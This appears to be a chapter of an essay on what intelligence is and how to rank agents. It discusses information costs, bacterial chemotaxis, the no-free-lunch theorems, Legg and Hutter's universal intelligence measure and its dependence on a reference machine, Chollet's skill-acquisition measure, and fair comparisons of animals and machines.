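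Blackwell's theorem ranks some pairs of information sources, such as a sharp photograph and a blurred copy of it, but it leaves most pairs of real senses unranked. A dog can follow a trail that its owner can't smell, and the owner can read a sign that means nothing to the dog. Neither could get the other's information by blurring their own, so the theorem doesn't rank either above the other.

### When information has a price

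By Blackwell's theorem, extra information never hurts an agent if acquiring it takes no resources, since the agent can ignore it. But real agents need time, energy, brain tissue or attention to acquire information, so it can make sense for them to know less than they could.

One way to include the price is to look for the behaviour that maximises

$E[U(w,a)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, I(W;A)$

The term $E[U(w,a)]$ is the average score, as before. $I(W;A)$ is the *mutual information* between world states and actions, which measures how much an observer could learn about the world by watching what the agent does:

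$I(W;A) = \sum_{w,a} p(w)\,p(a \mid w) \log \frac{p(a \mid w)}{p(a)}$

If the agent does the same thing whatever the world is like, its actions carry no information about the world. If half the mushrooms are edible and a forager eats exactly those, her actions carry one bit per mushroom, since each one answers the yes-or-no question of whether that mushroom is edible. The factor $1/\beta$ is the number of points deducted per bit of information, so a large $\beta$ means a small deduction. Claude Shannon studied this kind of trade-off in his theory of communication, and the economist Christopher Sims used it to model people who can't pay attention to everything.

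The best behaviour has the form

$p(a \mid w) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{\beta U(w,a)}}{Z(w)}$

where $Z(w)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ overall, so it works like a habit. The exponential pulls the agent away from the habit and towards whatever pays best in state $w$, and it pulls harder as information gets cheaper. The habit is itself an average of the agent's behaviour across all states. To find the solution, one guesses a habit, works out the behaviour, updates the habit to match, and repeats until nothing changes.

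As $\beta$ grows without limit, the agent takes the best action in every state. As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the agent stops responding to the state and always does whatever is best on average. For the mushrooms, with natural logarithms, the formula gives:

| $\beta$ | Share of edible ones eaten | Share of poisonous ones eaten | Bits per mushroom | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.48 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
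| 1 | 52% | 5% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.2% | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| unlimited | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

At $\beta = 1$, each bit of information takes about 0.69 points off the forager's score. Recognising every mushroom would therefore lose her more than the 0.5 points it earns. The forager in the second row makes many mistakes but comes out slightly ahead, because she uses only 0.15 points on information. Almost all her mistakes are leaving edible mushrooms behind, since wrongly leaving a mushroom loses fewer points than wrongly eating one.

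Ann's actions carry 0.28 bits about whether a mushroom is edible, more than the 0.22 bits in that row, but she scores slightly less. She makes both kinds of mistake equally often because the colours happen to work that way. So how well an agent can do depends on which mistakes its information prevents, as well as how much information it has.

The formula is limited because it penalizes information but not computation. A program that tests whether a large number is prime outputs at most one bit of information, whether it takes a millisecond or a year. $I(W;A)$ is therefore a reasonable measure of how demanding a task is when the difficulty lies in getting information from the senses to the muscles, but a poor one when it lies in working out what the information implies.

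It also doesn't separate seeing from acting. In 2015 Tim Genewein and colleagues studied a version with two stages, in which the world state $w$ produces a percept $x$, the percept produces an action, and each stage has its own price:

$E[U(w,a)] - \frac{1}{\beta_1} I(W;X) - \frac{1}{\beta_2} I(X;A)$

The agent now has to choose its perception as well as its policy. The best percepts group together the states that call for the same action, even if the agent could perceive the world more accurately. Knowing which of the four kinds a mushroom belongs to takes 1.72 bits on average. Knowing only whether it is edible takes one bit and earns the same 0.5 points, so perceiving colour would use more bits without improving the score. If the penalty on the action stage is so high that the agent does the same thing every time, it has no reason to perceive anything.

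### How much a bacterium knows

*E. coli* is one of the few organisms for which researchers have measured this kind of information flow and compared it with performance. *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2021) compares how fast a cell climbs a chemical gradient with the fastest it could climb given the information it gets.

The measurement is tricky because a cell's own swimming causes the changes in concentration that it senses. Even a cell that ignored the chemical completely would show a correlation between how it moved and what it met. Mattingly and colleagues avoided this by taking the problem apart. They tracked freely swimming cells to find out how quickly the concentration would change around them in a gradient. They then stuck other cells to glass and repeatedly raised and lowered the concentration of an attractant by 10%. Fluorescent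 proteins showed how CheA, an enzyme near the start of the cell's signalling pathway, responded in 442 cells. Recordings from 262 cells at a constant concentration showed how much the enzyme's activity fluctuates when nothing is happening. From the size of the signal, the response and the noise, they could calculate how much information about the changing concentration gets as far as the enzyme:

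$\dot{I} \approx 0.22\,g^2 \text{ bits per second}$

Here $g$ is the steepness of the gradient per millimetre. For the gradients in the swimming tests, with $g$ from 0.1 to 0.4, the formula gives between 0.002 and 0.035 bits per second. These figures are a little uncertain, because a later paper from the same group gives about 0.01 bits per second for a gradient a centimetre long, about five times what the formula gives. All these rates are far below the roughly one bit per second a cell would need to know whether things were getting better or worse before each tumble. Even at 0.035 bits per second, a cell takes nearly half a minute to collect one bit, and by then it has usually tumbled many times.

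Mattingly and colleagues also derived a limit on a cell's average speed up the gradient, however the cell uses its information. As a fraction of swimming speed, this limit grows with the square root of the information rate. At a hundredth of a bit per second, it is about 6%. In the steepest gradient, real cells drifted upwards at about 1.7 micrometres per second while swimming at 22.6, or just under 8% of their swimming speed. Across the gradients, they reached about 66% of the limit. So a typical cell has very little information for nearly every decision, but it gets most of the benefit that this information allows.

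However, the cell misses most of the information around it. Attractant molecules reach the cell at random, and in 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria come close to the limit this randomness imposes on sensing. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, tested the idea by calculating how much an ideal observer could learn from the arrivals. In very shallow gradients, the cells' enzyme carried at most about 1.4% as much relevant information. This rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient, mainly because the ideal observer had less additional information to gain. Kamino (2026), in *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*, attributes the loss to noise inside the cell.

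The two results are compatible because they concern different steps. The cell loses about 99% of the available information on the way to the enzyme and then makes good use of what remains. Since speed scales with the square root of information, this loss should reduce speed by about 90%.

A cell that judges the direction of a gradient correctly only slightly more often than chance still makes progress, because its small advantages add up over many runs. Mattingly and colleagues argue that Berg and Purcell were wrong to assume that a cell has to work out the direction on every run.

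Robert Endres, a biophysicist at Imperial College London, doubts that the lost information matters as much as this suggests. In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), he argues that noise makes some of a bacterium's runs too short and others too long, but that in a shallow gradient these errors cancel out, leaving its average progress the same as it would be without noise. He cites experiments in which bacterial drift varied by only a few percent across a wide range of noise levels. He argues that noise directly reduces the progress of larger cells, such as the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, because they compare concentrations across their bodies and then choose a direction, so they go the wrong way if they misjudge the gradient.

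However, the later experiments by Mattingly and colleagues included simulations in which ideal cells climbed several times faster than realistic ones. Endres replies that such comparisons remain within the same information-theoretic framework. Both sides may be right, but about different questions. His calculation holds fixed how strongly the cell responds to a change in concentration, and at a fixed strength the errors can cancel. But a cell with a cleaner signal could respond more strongly, which would let it climb faster.

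### Do perception and action evolve together?

Bryson writes in her chapter for lawyers that organisms can exploit only the opportunities they perceive. They also "tend only to perceive what they are equipped to exploit", so perception and action evolve together.

The mushroom example shows why this should be roughly true. Recognising poisonous mushrooms is no use to someone who can't eat any, and being able to eat is no use to someone who can't tell the mushrooms apart, since she should leave them all. Together the two abilities are worth 0.5 points per mushroom. They don't have to appear fully formed, so they can evolve together in small steps. A crude sense of colour is already worth 0.2 points to an animal that eats, and from there a small improvement in either ability increases the benefit of improving the other.

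Models of swimming cells suggest that the two have to match in strength as well. Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, measured information flowing in both directions: from the surroundings to the cell's internal signal, and from that signal, through the cell's movement, back to what it senses next. In their model of a cell that senses the gradient across its body, the best strength of response in a shallow gradient is

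$J^* = F\sqrt{D_v / D_f}$

where $D_f$ is the noise in sensing, $D_v$ is the noise in movement, and $F$ is how quickly the internal signal fades. If the sensory noise becomes four times as large, the cell should respond half as strongly. A cell that responds too strongly has plenty of information flowing both ways and still navigates badly, because it chases noise. In their simulations of *E. coli*, too, a stronger response improved climbing only up to a point. These are results about models, but they give a reason to expect evolution to adjust sensing and movement to each other.

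The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had developed a richer version of Bryson's idea in the early twentieth century. He held that each species lives in its own perceived world, which he called its *Umwelt*, made up of the few features of its surroundings that matter to its way of life. His best-known example is the tick. It waits on a twig, blind and deaf, until it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off through their skin, and then it drops. If it lands on something warm, it feels its way to a spot with little hair and starts to suck blood. Everything else in the forest makes no difference to it. (Later research has complicated the story. Many ticks also respond to carbon dioxide, and most grab hold of a passing animal instead of dropping.)

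The tick fits the notation, with three contexts, three actions and an observation function that discards almost all information about its surroundings. But Uexküll would not have accepted this description as complete, because he thought an animal is a subject for which things have meaning, more like the operator of a machine than the machine itself. Bryson's definition leaves out that part of his idea, as well as the conscious knowledge that Romanes included in his.

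People do not fit Bryson's claim well. They could see thousands of stars long before anybody could navigate by them, and they can tell apart countless shades and melodies that have never helped anyone find food. The most likely reason is that good eyes and ears serve many purposes. An eye sharp enough to spot a distant predator can also see the stars, and filtering them out might have required extra machinery. Bryson's claim still holds because it includes the word "tend", which allows for exceptions. Unused perception can also become valuable later, as seeing the stars did when people began navigating at sea.

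### Where the context comes from

The mushroom problem was easy partly because somebody had already reduced the forest to four kinds of mushroom and two possible actions. A real forager encounters leaves, shadows, insects, half-eaten stalks and the sound of rain. Perhaps the intelligent part is working out that colour and smell are what matter, after which almost anyone could fill in the mapping.

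In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that AI researchers did the hard part of their programs' work themselves, by reducing a messy scene to a few facts. A program might work out that a hungry person should stand on a chair to reach some bananas, but only after a researcher had described the room as containing a person, a chair and bananas, and had stated that people can stand on chairs. Applied to Bryson's definition, the objection is that "transforms a context into action" leaves out the hardest step, which is reducing the world to a context.

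Bryson lists perceiving contexts as a requirement, and she says that in every machine someone has to connect a source of data to a representation before any learning can begin. But she doesn't explain how a system comes to have the right contexts, or how much credit its designer deserves for them.

How perception shapes the mapping depends partly on where one draws the line between percept and context. Suppose a camera watches a pan of milk and produces pictures made of 1,000 black or white dots. If the percepts are "frothing" and "not frothing", the mapping has two entries and is easy to write. If the percepts are the pictures themselves, there are about $10^{301}$ of them, and the mapping has to give the right action for froth from any angle and in any light. In this second case, recognising froth is part of turning a context into an action, and it is nearly all of the difficulty. A neural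 network that learns from raw pictures does this without anyone telling it what froth looks like. The definition can therefore include recognition, provided that the percepts are what the sensors deliver and not somebody's summary of it.

Someone must still choose the sensors and decide what counts as success. The two-stage formula of Genewein and colleagues can be used to find which distinctions are worth making, but only once someone has listed the possible world states and scored every action in each of them. Jaeger and colleagues hold that no algorithm can fully work out what is relevant, and they would say that writing this list already requires deciding what is relevant, which is the whole problem.

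*E. coli* shows that a system can end up with useful contexts without anyone listing them. Mattingly and colleagues note that it is often unclear beforehand which information matters for a task. They had to do a calculation to establish that what matters for climbing a chemical gradient is information about how fast the concentration is changing now, rather than, say, how high it is. The bacterium doesn't do this calculation, because natural selection has already determined what it responds to.

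The objection identifies something the definition leaves unexplained, but it doesn't show the definition is wrong. What it identifies does affect how much credit a system deserves. A program that turns down the gas when someone types "the milk is frothing" may save the same pans of milk as a robot that has to detect the froth itself, but the person at the keyboard has done most of the program's work by noticing the froth. The same difficulty affects tests in which people and machines receive the same problem in different forms.

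## What it means to be more intelligent

Bryson's definition covers the thermostat, the tick and the cook, but it gives no rule for ranking them. Its parts suggest that one system could be more intelligent than another because it tells more contexts apart, has more actions to choose from, or chooses better among them. It could also find equally good actions with less computing or less delay, learn a good mapping from less experience, or do well in a wider range of environments. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, preferred this last ranking. In 1976 they proposed judging a system by how well it reaches given goals when its tasks vary and become harder or more complicated, in a passage Frasca-Spada quotes.

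Among people, these rankings agree often enough that we can use one word for all of them. McCarthy notes that children who can repeat back a long string of digits also tend to have other intellectual abilities. But even a very limited computer can repeat back digits, so we can infer almost nothing from this about what else it can do.

The rankings can easily conflict. Beth could tell more mushrooms apart than Ann, but she ate the same ones. The kitchen program that calculated the ideal moment to turn off the gas found a better answer than the one that checked for froth, but usually after the milk had boiled over. Extra contexts and actions can also slow down learning, because there are more possible mappings to choose from. A cook with three contexts and two actions has 8 possible mappings, while one with six contexts and four actions has 4,096.

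A system that learns quickly may eventually do worse than one that learns slowly. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 points a turn. Another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2 points a turn, and then earns a full point every turn. After 100 turns, the first agent leads by about 90 points to 36. The second overtakes it after turn 640, so which agent did better depends on how many turns we count.

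Legg and Hutter illustrate range with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

### When one agent dominates another

In some cases we don't have to choose between rankings. One agent *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every environment we are considering and better in at least one. Suppose three agents play chess and cook, and get a score between 0 and 1 for each:

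| Agent | Chess | Cooking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A and B both dominate C, so C comes last however much we care about chess or cooking. But neither A nor B dominates the other. If chess and cooking count equally, A wins:

$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.50$

If chess gets a weight of 0.3 and cooking 0.7, B wins:

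$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41, \qquad 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.50$

The lead changes when chess gets three sevenths (about 43%) of the weight. The lead also depends on the scoring scale. If we mark chess out of 2 and keep the second set of weights, A leads again, 0.68 to B's 0.65. Dominance doesn't depend on the scale, but like Blackwell's ordering of senses, it leaves many pairs unranked.

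Adding environments tends to make this worse, because each new one is another chance for the weaker agent to win. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that if we include every environment a computer could simulate, no agent dominates any other. For any two agents, they find the first situation in which the two act differently. They then construct an environment that leads to that situation, gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that acts as the supposedly worse one does, and gives nothing to any other agent. They call these "buddy environments", and every agent has some, including one that always does nothing.

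Most people would say that a buddy environment shouldn't count for much. That is reasonable, but it means some environments must count for more than others.

### No free lunch

We can avoid favouring any environment by giving them all the same weight. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) shows that if we do this, whatever a search algorithm gains on one class of problems it loses on the rest, so all search algorithms do equally well on average.

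The smallest interesting case has two boxes, each of which is empty or contains a coin. One searcher always opens the left box first, and the other always starts with the right. Neither opens a box twice.

| Left box | Right box | Left-first finds a coin | Right-first finds a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin | coin | on look 1 | on look 1 |
| coin | empty | on look 1 | on look 2 |
| empty | coin | on look 2 | on look 1 |
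| empty | empty | never | never |

Each searcher finds a coin on the first look in two of the four arrangements, on the second look in one, and not at all in the other. They are therefore equally good over all four.

With three boxes instead of two, a searcher can use what it finds in the first box to decide which to open next, but this doesn't help either. If the first box contains a coin, four arrangements are still possible, and each of the other boxes contains a coin in two of them. The same is true if the first box is empty. When we average over every arrangement, what a searcher has seen doesn't help it predict what it hasn't seen.

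Wolpert had already proved similar theorems about learning from examples. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) explains that, for any level of error, the number of possible situations in which a learning algorithm makes that much error is the same for every algorithm. On average across all possible situations, a cook who has watched a thousand pans of milk boil over and expects the next one to do so predicts no better than one who expects it to freeze.

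If every possible world deserved equal weight, "more intelligent" would therefore mean nothing across all problems. But the theorem doesn't show that they do. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, warns against reading the theorems as recommending a uniform distribution, which he uses as a tool for proving other results. He still insists that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another is assuming something about how it suits the problems, even if they chose it because it did best on examples they had held back for testing.

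*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact condition under which all algorithms tie on a finite set of problems. Every problem must be equally likely, and the set must be *closed under permutation*. For the boxes, this means that shuffling the contents of any arrangement always gives an arrangement in the set. Removing "left empty, right coin" from the table breaks this condition, and the left-first searcher becomes better because it now finds a coin on its first look whenever there is one.

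Very few sets meet the condition. Ten boxes have 1,024 arrangements, which can form about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$ sets, and only 2,047 of those are closed under permutation. Igel and Toussaint also argue that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be among them. For example, the temperature of milk on a stove changes only slightly from one second to the next. If we shuffled the readings, they would jump between cold and boiling, which doesn't happen on a real stove.

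*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes a similar case about machine learning. Nearly all possible data sets are too irregular to describe much more briefly than by listing their contents, but such data sets are extremely rare in practice. Real problems share structure, and the paper argues that neural networks are well suited to it.

So the theorem is a weak objection to ranking agents by how well they do in our world. But it does show that any such ranking requires an assumption about which problems matter or are likely to come up.

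### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter proposed a single set of weights for all environments. They start from an informal definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, represented as a policy that takes its whole history into account. $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and $\mu$ is one of them. On each turn the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. It can't be more than 1, because Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. This limit also settles how much early rewards count relative to later ones,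 since each environment has its own schedule of rewards.

$K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment. For a string of symbols $x$, it is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string:

$K(x) = \min_p \{\, l(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$

where $l(p)$ is the length of program $p$ and $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A trillion coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, since the shortest program would have to contain more or less the whole list. For an environment, $K$ is the length of the shortest program that picks it out from a numbered list of all of them.

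Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Legg and Hutter give two reasons for a scheme of this kind. First, there are infinitely many environments, so equal weights can't add up to a finite total. Second, they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth. People who answer 10 are assuming that simple patterns are more likely.

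Legg and Hutter accept that assuming a pattern will continue can be fatal. In one example, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Answering "yes" wins the note and "no" loses it, so by the thirteenth note a sensible person says yes, but this time the man shoots them. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter think the first person still made the more intelligent choice. Their formula allows for this because it averages over environments and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, which are usually the ones where the pattern continues.

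The weights depend on how complex an environment is, not how hard it is. An environment with very elaborate rules might still give full reward whatever the agent does, so even doing nothing would be a perfect policy.

Deep Blue scores very low on this measure, because it can only play chess, and chess takes a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that records which action has worked best after each observation and usually repeats it. They rank a learner that also remembers the previous turn above that one, since it can discover, for example, that a game rewards alternating between two actions. They rank a learner that looks two turns ahead above both. In their example, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a tiny reward each turn, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a bigger one. Climbing and sliding earns about five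 times as much reward as resting for two turns, but an agent that considers only its next reward will keep resting, except when it tries something at random.

These orderings are plausible, though Legg and Hutter argue for them informally. The learner with the longer memory doesn't dominate the other, because it has more contexts to learn about and so learns more slowly in environments where only the latest observation matters. It ranks higher only if its gains in other environments outweigh that delay.

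The measure doesn't account for how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter say that limits on resources don't belong in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because it had a smaller brain. They treat intelligence per unit of computation as a separate and useful quantity. They also accept that Block's table would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments.

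Delay doesn't affect the score either, because the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment waits for the agent to act. The slow kitchen program would save every pan. If we counted each tick of the clock as a turn, delay would matter, but memory and energy use still wouldn't affect the score. Bounded optimality includes limits on time, memory and energy. McCarthy thought that chess programs used computation in place of understanding, so he would also have wanted to examine the computation.

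Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in every case. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a sample of randomly generated environments, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical test of this kind. José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test uses a version of complexity that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. People or programs taking the test continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (complexity 9, answer m) or c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (complexity 14, answer d). Legg and Hutter object that test-takers only observe the sequence, while success in the world also requires taking action.

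*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. The examples from intelligence tests don't answer this objection, since they show only that the people who write the tests like simple patterns. A better defence is that simple patterns have worked well so far in our world, but this supports giving more weight to environments like ours, and many of the shortest programs describe environments nothing like ours.

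### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose that on one reference machine the shortest program for chess takes 10 bits and the shortest for cooking takes 12. (Real ones would be far longer.) Chess then gets four times the weight of cooking, and if these are the only environments, A averages 0.76 and B averages 0.5. On a second machine, which has recipes built in, cooking takes 10 bits and chess takes 12. A now averages 0.34 and B still averages 0.5, so the ranking reverses.

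For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs if we add a translator, so changing machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator, however long the programs are. A ten-bit change is trivial when we measure the complexity of a long book, but it can multiply or divide an environment's weight by 1,024, because weights halve with every added bit.

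Legg and Hutter said in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking. Leike and Hutter later used AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined in 2000, to show how large this effect can be. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives each the weight $2^{-K}$, updates the weights as it observes more, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but it gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, as long as both use the same reference machine.

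Leike and Hutter gave AIXI a different machine, one that makes a certain threat very short to describe. The threat can be tied to any policy a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing. In the threatening environment, everything goes on as usual as long as the agent keeps to this policy, but if it ever departs from it, it never gets any reward again. An AIXI that starts out taking the threat seriously will keep to the policy unless its prospects are already very poor. As long as it does, it sees exactly what it would see if the threat were empty, so it never finds out whether the threat is real. If the policy is to predict every third digit of a sequence correctly and get the others wrong, AIXI will do that too, making its predictions less accurate than coin flips.

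With a machine like this, AIXI can score as close as we like to the lowest possible intelligence. We can also leave AIXI unchanged and instead choose a machine for the measure on which AIXI scores almost nothing and other agents score almost 1. For any policy that a computer could follow, including "do nothing", some machine gives it very nearly the highest score.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the dependence explicit by including the weights in the definition. It shows that an agent has the highest intelligence exactly when it acts optimally given initial expectations that match those weights. On this account, a high score means acting well given certain expectations about the world, but the formula doesn't show that those expectations are right.

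Legg and Hutter replied that we should use a simple reference machine, because they expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to the ranking of highly capable agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried favouring machines that other machines can imitate with short programs, but he found that the calculation does not converge. We could also require short translators to and from a standard machine, but then we would have to choose that machine. Even this requirement might not exclude the machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs. By their figures, if AIXI keeps to the policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.01, the translator in one direction needs only 7 bits. The length of the translator in the other direction depends partly on the policy,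 and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description.

Another proposal is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that good exploration can reduce the harm done by a bad choice of machine. An agent that sometimes tries forbidden actions will discover if the threat is empty, but it will lose everything if the threat is real. Leike and Hutter point out that the agents with the relevant guarantees have to take actions they expect to have very bad results. Exploration also changes only the agent, so it leaves open which machine to use for the measure.

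These theorems are about the worst case. They show that the measure isn't objective, but they don't show that sensible people using ordinary programming languages would disagree about whether a dog is more intelligent than a thermostat. The choice of language is likely to matter more the closer two agents are in intelligence and the more they differ in what they are good at.

Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, thinks a better choice of machine wouldn't solve the problem. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, he argues that software has no behaviour of its own, because what a program does depends on the hardware that interprets it. He says that treating AIXI as a pure program with a certain level of intelligence repeats Descartes's mistake of separating mind from body. He proposes describing the agent, including its body, as part of its environment. This fits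 Bryson's view that an algorithm on paper isn't intelligent.

Bennett also rejects simplicity as a guide. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023) recommends the *weakest* hypothesis that fits the data, roughly the one that rules out the fewest possibilities. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, learners that chose this way generalised correctly between 1.1 and 5 times as often as learners that chose the shortest description. His proof that no other rule dominates this one assumes that all tasks in his framework are equally likely, so it also depends on a choice of weights. The experiments used only small arithmetic problems, which are not much evidence about the world at large.

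### Skill, experience and prior knowledge

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster, but the adult avoids many mistakes the child makes. Their measure counts both learning and performance, because a fast learner starts earning rewards sooner. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet separates the two. He treats skill as a product of intelligence and defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill.

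Chollet thinks that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence because there are other ways to get it. Engineers can build the answers in, or train a system on so many examples that little is new to it. So he compares how much a system has to generalise with what it was given. In outline, his formula averages this ratio over a chosen range of tasks:

$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$

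Priors are the task-relevant information the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what practice covered. If practice covered everything on the test, the difficulty is zero, and a system that memorised its answers gets no credit for them.

Suppose three systems learn to play a game equally well, so that someone watching them would see no difference. The difficulty is 0.6 for each. The first had priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 2. The second had the same priors but practised far more, with experience of 1.1, so it scores 0.5. The third needed only 0.3 of experience because its designers had built in priors of 0.9, and it also scores 0.5.

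Chollet says that a measure of intelligence is always tied to some range of tasks, and he doesn't try to cover all environments. He says we should compare general AI with human intelligence, using systems that start with similar knowledge. Choosing human tasks openly avoids the problem of the reference machine, but it also means giving up Legg and Hutter's hope for a measure that isn't centred on people.

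People mean more by "more intelligent" than learning efficiently. A doctor with forty years' experience may learn slowly and still be much better at diagnosis than a brilliant first-year student. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring skill is a process. In Bryson's terms, Chollet ranks systems by how *cognitive* they are, meaning how well they improve their mapping, but the doctor's advantage is the mapping she already has.

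Priors are also hard to measure. A baby has learned almost nothing, but hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped its brain. If we count all of that as prior knowledge, people look less efficient than if we start counting at birth. Adding priors to experience also requires a common unit, and the unit affects the ranking much as the scoring scale did for chess and cooking.

### Letting environments vote

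All these measures add up or average scores, so a huge win in one environment can make up for many small losses. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) instead treats the comparison between agents as an election in which the environments are the voters. Each environment votes for the agent that earns more in it, or for a tie. A win by 10,000 points counts the same as a win by 0.00001, because every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times bigger or smaller.

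Simple majority voting has a well-known flaw. Suppose three agents get these scores in three environments:

| Agent | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If majorities decide which is more intelligent, A is more intelligent than B, B than C, and C than A, each by two votes to one.

Suppose a voting rule must always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous votes, and rank any two candidates only by how voters rank those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, the only such rule is to let a single voter decide everything. For intelligence, that would mean judging agents by one environment, and Alexander shows why this is a bad idea. If chance plays no part in that environment, we can record a brilliant agent's actions there and build a second agent that gets the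 same score by repeating them, while ignoring everything it perceives.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply if there are infinitely many voters, so Alexander uses an infinite list of environments as the voters. He decides the election with an *ultrafilter*, a rule that determines which sets of environments are big enough to win. Exactly one of any set and its complement wins. Adding environments to a winning set can't make it lose, and the overlap of two winning sets also wins. This last condition prevents circular rankings, because if A beats B in one winning set and B beats C in another, then A beats C in the overlap, so A ranks above C.

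*Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this method because it makes theorems easier to prove than Legg and Hutter's infinite sum does. Alexander proved one about teams. Suppose one member of a team plays if the first observation is an even number, and the other plays if it is odd. If each member is more intelligent than their counterpart on a rival team, then the team is more intelligent too. This isn't guaranteed if intelligence is measured by average score. One member might lose narrowly to their counterpart whenever the first observation is even and win by a lot whenever it is odd, while the other does the reverse. Each would have a better average than their counterpart, but the team would lose in every environment because it would use each member only where they are weaker.

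The method can't be used as a practical test. Mathematicians can prove that ultrafilters without a single deciding voter exist, but nobody can write one down. Under any such ultrafilter, a finite set of environments can never settle a comparison, so even a billion test results would not show which agent is more intelligent. Alexander also assumes that agents are fixed and never act at random, and says that his definition isn't really appropriate for people.

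Voting doesn't avoid the choice of weights either. If A wins in every even-numbered environment on the list and B wins in every odd-numbered one, which agent ranks higher depends on the choice of ultrafilter. Alexander found another such choice when he considered agents that stop playing once they have earned a certain number of points. Stopping early can't improve an agent's score if environments never take points away, but if they do, the agent that stops may keep points that a more ambitious one goes on to lose. He concludes that which of the two is more intelligent then depends on how much risk we are willing to accept.

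## How to compare humans and machines fairly

Gibbons used to do badly on a standard test of animal intelligence. An experimenter attaches a string to food that is out of reach, and the animal has to pull in the string. In harder versions, only one of several strings leads to food. Other apes and many monkeys could do this, but gibbons mostly couldn't, so they looked rather stupid.

In 1967 the primatologist Benjamin Beck pointed out that the strings lay on a flat surface. Gibbons travel by swinging from branches, and their long, hooked fingers and short thumbs make it very hard to pick up anything thin from a floor. Beck raised the strings to about shoulder height, and the gibbons solved the problems.

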